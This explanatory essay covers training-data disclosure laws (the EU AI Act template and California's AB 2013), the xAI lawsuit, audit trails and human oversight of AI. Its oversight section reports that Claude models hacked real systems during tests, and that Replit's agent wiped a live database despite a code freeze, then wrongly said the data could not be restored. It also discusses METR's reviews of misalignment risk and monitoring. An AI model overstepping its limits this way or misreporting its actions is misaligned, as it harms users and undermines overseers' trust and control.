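The affected person may be the only one who can spot the mistake. For example, an applicant would know at once that the software had missed the ten years of experience on page 2 of a CV. The GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their data, but the leaked email also contains other applicants' details, and an impostor could request someone else's file. The employer can mask the other names and check the applicant's identity. If the applicant asks for erasure instead, the employer should offer a copy first, because the entry may be the only evidence of an unfair rejection.

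## Publishing summaries of training data

A rejected job applicant can ask the employer for a copy of the log entry, but a credit union whose mortgage page ended up in a training set has no such relationship with the model's developer and may not even know who the developer is. It has to rely on what developers publish. EU law has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, and a similar California law has been in force since January 2026. Japan issued a non-binding code in August 2026.

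### The EU template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including an open-source one, to publish a summary of the content used to train it. A general-purpose model is one that can perform many different tasks. The provider must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists the template's fields.

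| Part of the template | What the provider must publish | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider, the model version, any model it builds on, and the EU release date | The base model's data, if that model has its own summary |
| Overall data | Kinds of media, a size range for each, types of content, languages and the latest collection date | The exact size and the mix of sources |
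| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset with a link, and a general description of the rest | The names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether it has any, and the kinds of media | Who licensed it |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public, and a general description of the rest | Names that are not public |
| Crawled websites | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and individual pages |
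| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and which services | How much it used |
| Synthetic data | Whether it used any, and which models wrote it | The prompts |
| Other sources | A description in words, for example of digitised books or human labels | A list of individual works |
| Processing | Measures to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | How it chose data to make the model more capable |

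A provider has to name a public dataset only if it is large, meaning that it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that kind used in training, so it never has to name more than 33 public text datasets. A developer that trains on 5 trillion tokens of public text has to name only the datasets with more than 150 billion tokens. Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, would have about 26 billion tokens if each book averaged 130,000, so the developer could describe it in general terms without naming it.

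The size ranges are also very wide. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so providers would tick the same box for OPEN-1B's 400 billion training tokens and Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion.

A credit union would probably not find its website in the summary's list of domains. A provider has to list only the 10% of domains that supplied the most content, which would be 100,000 if it crawled a million, and smaller companies can stop at 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The list also covers only sites that the provider crawled itself or paid someone to crawl. If a page came from Common Crawl, the provider only has to name that collection and link to it. The European Commission recommends that providers tell website owners on request whether they used a site that is not on the list, but does not require it.

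The summary is due when the model goes on the EU market. If the provider keeps training the model on new data, it has to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish one. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but will not check whether a particular work was in the training data.

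### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The statute lists twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces from a court order.

| Topic in AB 2013 | Closest field in the EU template |
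|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets, and the main crawled domains |
| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | None |
| 3. Number of data points, in ranges if necessary | One of three size ranges for each kind of media |
| 4. Types of data points | Types of content |
| 5. Whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, or is all in the public domain | No direct question |
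| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Whether it has licensed data |
| 7. Whether the data includes personal information | Whether it used user data |
| 8. Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | None |
| 9. Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | Measures on opt-outs and illegal content only |
| 10. When the developer collected the data, and whether it still does | Crawling dates and the latest collection date |
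| 11. When the developer first used the datasets | None |
| 12. Whether it used synthetic data | The same, along with the models that wrote it |

California's law therefore requires more information about purposes, while the EU's requires more about websites. The credit union doesn't get a list of pages to search under either law.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that AB 2013 covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and has no exemption for small companies or open models. The law exempts systems used only for security, for flying aircraft, or for national defence. Anyone who substantially modifies a system also counts as a developer, and fine-tuning can qualify. A Californian bank that opened BankGPT, a model fine-tuned on its call transcripts, to the public might therefore have to describe those transcripts.

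The statute contains no penalties. A committee of the state legislature said it would likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law.

### How researchers grade the EU summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, turned the EU template into 242 questions and used them to grade summaries. Each question belongs to one of six aspects of quality. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency grade. Accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness grade, which reflects whether someone could act on the information.

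An answer scores 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient. The researchers give more weight to important questions, then average the scores for each aspect and each section. Suppose a provider names its crawler, describes the crawler's behaviour vaguely and omits the list of domains. If these were three equally weighted questions about completeness, the provider would score (1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 3, or 50%, for completeness in that section.

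Blankvoort and colleagues' grades treat the template's optional fields as compulsory, so a provider can follow the law and still lose points. The grades also leave out questions that do not apply. Bria AI, which trains image models only on licensed pictures, scored 87% for transparency and 95% for usefulness, but the template requires hardly any information about licensed data, so readers learn much less from its summary than the grades suggest. One researcher did the scoring and another checked it, so the study does not measure how closely two people scoring separately would agree. The researchers also could not check the answers against the data itself.

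In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four documents labelled as summaries, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They also graded a document with a similar structure that came with Microsoft's Phi-4, giving it a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. Its answer to a question about training on public data was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

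### The results since enforcement began

Two of the researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which publishes the grades online. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the figures as of 7 August, five days after the AI Office gained its powers. By 2 December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models that the lab judged to lack one.

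The number of missing summaries more than doubled between August and December, but the share of cases for which the lab found a summary fell only slightly, from 66% (39 of 59) to 63% (80 of 126). Companies had released more models, and the lab had examined more of them. The enforcement date seems to have made a difference in China, where MiniMax was the only company with a summary in August, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had all published one by December.

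| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models judged to lack a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | 2 | B+ to A | A+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |

The last column depends partly on how the lab interprets the law. One summary can cover several models if their training data is the same and the summary names each one. Google published one document for what it called the "Gemma/Gemini Pro family", and the lab could not tell exactly which models the document covered. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab concedes that OpenAI might not need a second summary if Sol was built from Luna without major changes.

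The lab's examples make the low grades easier to defend. Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected up to" a certain date, which leaves open when it collected the rest. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. A reader cannot tell from this whether Microsoft filtered the data for that model.

Most providers named Common Crawl without saying which release they used. The credit union would need to know the release to check whether the crawl captured its page before or after the correction. Even finding the page in the crawl would not show that a model had trained on it, because developers discard most of what they take from a crawl.

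In August, the lab found that no provider had said which websites it crawled, although the template requires a list. Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, so website owners would not know which name to block in robots.txt. The summary for xAI's Grok mentioned no measures to remove child sexual abuse material from the training data.

Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative had less reason to withhold information. The Apertus team already publishes its datasets and preparation code, so filling in the template mostly meant copying existing records. The large companies have competitors to consider, and several are defending copyright lawsuits in which a list of sources could become evidence. Their low grades may therefore reflect legal advice more than poor records. The lab cites a news report that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

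### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, covers much more than the two laws require. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build, release and monitor their main models. Its questions about data cover topics such as crawling, licensed sources, synthetic data and training set size. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

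Part of that fall comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition added questions about how companies acquire data, what people use the models for and how companies monitor that use, and it included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. A company that disclosed exactly as much as before could have lost points, so the 18-point drop is not a measure of growing secrecy. Comparing topics within one year is more reliable, and in 2025 training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least.

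A high score on the index does not guarantee a summary under EU law. IBM came first in 2025 with 95 points, yet the AI Accountability Lab lists four of its Granite models as lacking such a summary.

### xAI's challenge to the California law

On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The company posted a limited summary the next day, but argued that the law required more and was unconstitutional for three reasons:

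- The government would be taking its trade secrets without paying for them, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.
- The government would be forcing it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment.
- The law was too vague to follow, because it does not define terms such as "dataset".

*xAI v. Bonta* (Simpson, 2026) quotes xAI's complaint that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI later added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replied that the law calls only for general descriptions and that xAI had not identified any secret it would have to reveal. The state says the summaries help people compare AI systems and work out where biases or limitations might come from.

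On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training data law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle. But xAI had written about AI companies in general and had not claimed that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in an unusual way. On xAI's argument that the law was vague, Bernal noted that the company used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

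The free speech argument was closer. US courts are most suspicious of laws that compel speech about opinion or politics, and less suspicious of laws that compel commercial speech. Bernal decided the summaries were probably commercial because they tell customers about a product. California would then have to show that the law directly serves a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. He considered a more lenient test for plain factual disclosures, but thought the Supreme Court had mostly confined it to misleading advertisements. Under the test he chose, xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, which was not enough to block the law at that stage.

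xAI relied on this uncertainty in its appeal to the Ninth Circuit. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), the company argued that the state had offered no justification beyond "consumer curiosity", which the lower court had itself called insufficient. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief supporting California, which argues that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and test questions. In the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a free-speech organisation also supports the state, arguing that courts should be less strict with laws that promote accurate information about products.

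The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, since the law's twelve topics are only a minimum. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law during the lawsuit, so even a decision for California would leave the main constitutional questions open.

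The usefulness of summaries and the risk to trade secrets both depend on how detailed the summaries have to be. xAI's summary names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material, which reveals little to competitors but is equally unhelpful to customers. The argument for secrecy is strongest for mixing ratios and filters, because a competitor could copy them directly. It is weaker for a list of websites, because site owners can already see a crawler's visits in their own records, although they cannot see whether the developer trained on what it collected.

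A broad win for xAI could affect other laws. The legal think tank LawAI warns that xAI's arguments would call into question New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks. A bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, described by Lawfare, would have the Federal Trade Commission set rules for disclosing training data, and those rules could face the same objection.

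### Whether the contents matter without the reasons

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that more detail would solve the problem. A list of contents shows what a developer included but not why, and Orr argues that nobody can challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. For example, developers do not explain how their crawlers choose which pages to fetch first, though earlier research suggests that such choices can favour older, well-connected English-language sites. Like the critics of datasheets written after the fact, Orr also objects to tidy accounts that hide the other choices a developer could have made.

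The criticism fits the EU template better than California's AB 2013. The Commission deliberately protected providers' exact curation methods, and the template requires only a general account of how they selected parts of large public datasets. AB 2013 requires developers to explain what their datasets are for and why they processed them, although a developer could meet that question with an answer that reveals nothing, such as "to improve quality".

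Some readers also need to know what the data contains. The credit union wants to know whether a developer used its page, and it could not learn this from an explanation of the developer's filtering policy. Researchers have already used lists of contents to find problems. For example, they traced leaked test questions through datasets whose makers had named their sources. The large companies' vague summaries are poor evidence that such lists would fail, because these companies have not yet published any.

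Orr is more convincing about harm to groups. Suppose a quality filter removes most pages written in Welsh. A summary could still truthfully list Welsh among the languages in the training data, and a Welsh speaker who found that the model wrote Welsh badly would not learn about the filter. To contest the decision, they would need to know what the filter removed, what the developer was trying to achieve and whether the developer had tried anything else. Just adding a field for reasons might produce more tidy stories. It would be better to publish extracts from a diary kept during the work, like the one Hutchinson and colleagues proposed.

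### What a fuller summary would contain

The invented entries below show how a provider could improve a typical summary.

| Typical entry | Fuller entry | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "We used Common Crawl" | The 40 releases used, each with its identifier | Look up which copies of a page were available to the developer |
| "We crawled publicly available websites" | A searchable list of every domain, with the crawler's name and dates | Check a site, then block the crawler |
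| "We may filter low-quality text" | The filter removed 35% of English pages and 80% of Welsh ones | Argue that the filter is unfair to Welsh speakers |
| "To improve performance" | In March the team compared two filters. It chose the stricter one because it raised English test scores, and nobody tested Welsh | Challenge the choice, or ask for the missing test |
| "We have licensed data" | The number of agreements and the kinds of publisher, with the names going only to the regulator | See roughly how much of the data somebody paid for |

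Some campaigners want developers to go further and list every copyrighted work. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) opposes a California bill that would require this, arguing that the necessary information often does not exist. The objection is sound for information about ownership. The Data Provenance Initiative could not find a licence for many of the datasets it audited, and a single web page can contain text and pictures by several people.

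Finding a known text in the training data is much easier than working out who owns everything in it. With a search tool such as OLMoTrace, a developer could let authors submit a passage, along with proof of ownership, and learn whether it is in the data. Like OLMoTrace, the service would miss reworded copies. It would also need to limit the number of searches so that a competitor could not use it to map the whole dataset.

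Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Recommendations*, suggest some easier improvements. The AI Office could host all the summaries on one website, since even the researchers struggled to find them. Providers could keep old versions of their summaries available and say whether each summary describes a new model or changes to an existing one. This distinction would matter for a model such as Apertus 1.5, which inherited most of its training from an earlier release. The AI Office could also replace some of the free-text fields with structured questions, which leave less room for vague phrases such as "may use".

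A more detailed summary could still be false. If a provider published a hash of its dataset manifest with the summary, a regulator who later demanded the manifest could check that nobody had rewritten it after a complaint. Showing that the model had trained on exactly the files it listed would require a separate proof of training.

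## How reviewers use records to oversee a system

Records help prevent harm only if someone with the power to act reads them. A reviewer has to notice a problem, reconstruct what happened, decide what to do, and check that the remedy worked. Noticing the problem can be the hardest part, as Anthropic found in the summer of 2026.

### Finding four incidents in millions of transcripts

During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a set that the search had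 missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 90 working years. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16.

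In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It announced changes and notified the affected parties. Reviewers cannot tell from old transcripts whether the changes work, so they also need to examine what the models do afterwards.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

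Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
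- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The log therefore needs to identify both of them.

Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. They must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. A bank meets the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. Like the logging rules, these duties will first apply in December 2027.

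Neither article specifies how many outputs a person must check or how long a check should take. An employer could give a recruiter a button to stop the system and still expect them to confirm 400 rejections in one morning.

### An audit trail that includes decisions

The audit-trail framework that Ojewale and colleagues published in January 2026 records human decisions in the same log as technical changes.

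| Stage | Technical events | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Data sources, filters, dataset versions, training settings | Approval to start training, exceptions for particular sources |
| Choosing a base model | Name, version, supplier, licence | Intended and excluded uses, who is responsible |
| Adaptation and testing | Fine-tuning runs, prompt templates, test results | Approval to release, with its scope and conditions |
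| Deployment | What is live, where, and with which settings | Who let it go live, who may reverse that |
| Operation | Use, guardrail alerts, signs of declining accuracy | Who handled an incident and what they decided |

People can record three kinds of decision. An approval allows something, such as a wider release. A waiver allows a departure from a normal control, within limits such as an end date. An attestation might state that the team has checked the data's licences. Each entry lists the person responsible, the reason, the models or datasets the decision covers, and any supporting documents.

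The framework consists of emitters, a store and an auditor interface. Emitters, small pieces of code attached to existing tools, write a log entry when, for example, fine-tuning starts or a prompt template changes. Managers enter their decisions in the same log through a short form. The store keeps the entries in order and links them in a hash chain. Reviewers use the auditor interface to verify the chain, filter entries by model, dataset or deployment, compare two versions, and export the relevant part of the log.

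A provider that will not share its log can give a customer a signed pointer to one entry, along with a few details that are safe to share, such as the model version. A customer that later obtains the full entry can check that it matches the pointer.

Ojewale and colleagues also released a small working version in Python. They say replaying the hash chain shows whether anyone has removed entries from the end of the log, but this works only if someone has kept the latest hash elsewhere. They have not yet tested whether investigators work faster or more accurately with such a trail.

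### Solving the complaint about BankGPT

Suppose the bank had kept an audit trail for BankGPT, and the customer who complained had used the assistant on 12 May. The investigators might find these invented entries:

| Entry | Date | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 January | Approval | The model risk committee allows the base model and version 7 of the call transcripts |
| 2 | 20 January | Fine-tuning finished | Model 1.0, trained on transcripts version 7 |
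| 3 | 2 February | Approval | Release to 5% of web users, if the assistant sends anyone who wants a recommendation to a loan officer |
| 4 | 3 February | Deployment | Model 1.0 with prompt template 3 |
| 5 | 9 April | Waiver | The head of digital channels lets template 4 run without a suitability test until 30 April |
| 6 | 10 April | Settings changed | Template 4 replaces template 3 |
| 7 | 15 April | Rollout changed | From 5% to 40% of web users |
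| 8 | 12 May, 10:14 | Answer given | Model 1.0, template 4, that day's catalogue, hashes of the question and answer, a link to the stored text |

They can then work through the questions raised by the complaint:

1. To identify the model, they filter for the assistant's deployments and take the last one before 10:14 on 12 May. This is entry 4, model 1.0. Searching for that model leads to entry 2 and version 7 of the transcripts.
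2. To see what the customer read, they follow the link in entry 8 and check the text against the hashes. The assistant quoted the correct rates and recommended an adjustable mortgage.
3. To find the active settings, they look for the last change before the conversation. Comparing the two templates shows that template 4 lacks the instruction to send customers to a loan officer.
4. To check whether this customer should have seen the assistant, they look at the feature flag. It gives every customer a fixed number from 0 to 99, and this customer's is 23. At 5%, only customers numbered 0 to 4 had access, so this customer gained access on 15 April.
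5. To find out who authorised the changes, they search for decisions that cover entries 6 and 7. The waiver for template 4 had expired 12 days before the conversation, and nobody had approved the wider rollout.
6. To look for emergency fixes, they list every change after launch and find only entries 6 and 7. A change that someone made directly on the server might have left no entry.
7. To learn whether the provider had changed the base model, they have to ask the provider. If it replaced the model behind the same name, the bank's trail would look exactly the same.

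The assistant had therefore broken a condition of its release, and the bank had failed to enforce two of its own controls. Ojewale and colleagues caution that an audit trail shows the order of events but not their causes, so the assistant might have recommended the same mortgage under template 3. The bank could test this by asking the model the question 100 times with each template. If it recommended a mortgage 4 times with the old template and 60 times with the new one, the change of template would be the likely cause, although the test would not prove what happened on 12 May.

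The bank would also have to interview people, because the trail does not show why somebody widened the rollout, whether the customer told the assistant their true income, or what branch staff told the customer afterwards.

The bank could then restore template 3, return the rollout to 5%, and search for everyone who received an answer under template 4. New entries would show that the changes had gone live, but not whether they had worked. To check that, reviewers could read 300 random answers from the following weeks. If none contained a recommendation, the true rate would probably be below 1%, because at a rate of 1% there is only about a 5% chance (0.99^300) that 300 random answers would contain none.

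The framework can also enforce a rule that every deployment needs an approval that covers it. The rule would have helped here only if it also covered settings and rollouts, because neither entry 6 nor entry 7 was a new deployment.

### The Replit agent's deletion of a database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs programs from plain-English instructions. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which meant the agent should not change anything without permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies, *The Register* and *Fortune* reported that month.

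Most of the public evidence came from chat screenshots that Lemkin posted. They showed the instruction not to make changes and the agent's later statement that it had run the command without permission. The agent also wrote that it could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried a rollback and it worked.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked", and many headlines repeated this. The explanation is poor evidence of why the agent ran the command, because the model generated it after the event. The database's own log would be a better source for the exact command, time and account. A list of available backups could have shown within minutes whether the data was recoverable.

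People also disagreed about who was to blame. Lemkin objected that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, while other developers criticised the decision to let an agent experiment on a live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. These changes were a better remedy than stricter instructions, because the agent had already ignored an instruction. Replit could check the separation by searching its logs for blocked attempts to change live data.

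### How well people and models find faults

Under Article 14, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people monitor a simulated flight. People without a computer aid responded to 97% of certain events, while people with a usually reliable aid responded to only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to announce them.

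Incorrect AI suggestions can mislead experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A recruiter who sees a score of "41 out of 100" before opening a CV is in a similar position, so it would be safer to have the recruiter record a judgement before seeing the score for at least a sample of applicants.

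Reviewers who receive frequent alerts may get used to dismissing them. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49–96% of drug safety alerts. Overriding them was often reasonable because many were irrelevant, but the habit makes it easier to dismiss an important one. Checking 200 alerts a day for two minutes each also takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, which leaves little time to investigate any of them further.

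In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) compare finding errors in fluent AI text to looking for discoloured pixels in a photograph. They object that organisations often hold human monitors responsible without giving them enough power to intervene.

AI assistants can read far more records than human reviewers, but they did poorly in early tests of finding errors in them. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues gave models logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. On *TRAIL* (2025), a set of 148 agent logs with 841 known errors, the best model scored 11% for naming both the type and the location of an error. Models are much stronger now, so these scores probably understate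 what an assistant can do.

Better-designed records can make review easier for both people and models. A second, independent log helped in the tests by Dai and colleagues, and labelled fields made searches more precise in the Flight Recorder study. An organisation can measure how well its reviewers detect faults by mixing known ones into their queue, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted faults, they are probably missing many real ones too.

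### What outside auditors need to see

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows how much a reviewer's conclusions can depend on access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

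The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples that appeared only in the internal version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could easily have been too optimistic.

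Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither. Later reviews had different terms. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that on 15 October the company announced it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still redact confidential information.

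METR, which had extensive private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about whether the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, finding it plausible that they already had.

Outsiders, however, can check less of this work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, redactions hid nothing important to its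 conclusions. Without such a statement, readers cannot tell whether a redaction removed something important.

These cases suggest that an outside auditor's contract with an AI company should guarantee:

- a list of every log the company keeps, because Anthropic's fourth incident was in transcripts that its first search had left out
- the original entries and the tools to search them, as well as the company's own report
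- records of approvals and waivers, and interviews with the people who made those decisions
- evidence from outside the company's control, such as a customer's or supplier's log
- the right to publish conclusions and to say which of them depend on redacted evidence.

A regulator could receive the redacted parts in confidence. This would protect trade secrets and still let someone other than the auditor and the company check the conclusions.

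### Whether records only produce paperwork

Critics argue that such reviews can create the appearance of oversight while changing nothing. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has at the company. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting its acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

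Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, though METR lacks those supervisors' legal authority. Percy and d'Avila Garcez make a similar point about earlier boards of outside advisers, which could not change companies from within and ended up raising their concerns in public.

The bank example also supports the critics. Its audit trail accurately recorded that the waiver had expired, but the assistant kept giving advice for another 12 days. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that audit trails shift the burden of accountability from outside watchdogs to the companies they watch.

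Outside review has already had some effect. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident because it was preparing records for METR, and METR has publicly disagreed with the company about its warning threshold. METR's reviews can also change what a company publishes. After reviewing the February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version, though a critic could fairly object that a revision only replaces one document with another.

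Gyges is right that METR cannot force Anthropic to do anything, but a regulator with the power to stop a deployment would need the same logs, approvals and waivers to use that power well. Companies can also make records harder to ignore by linking them to controls. If BankGPT's software had switched back to template 3 when the waiver expired on 30 April, the customer would probably have been sent to a loan officer on 12 May.
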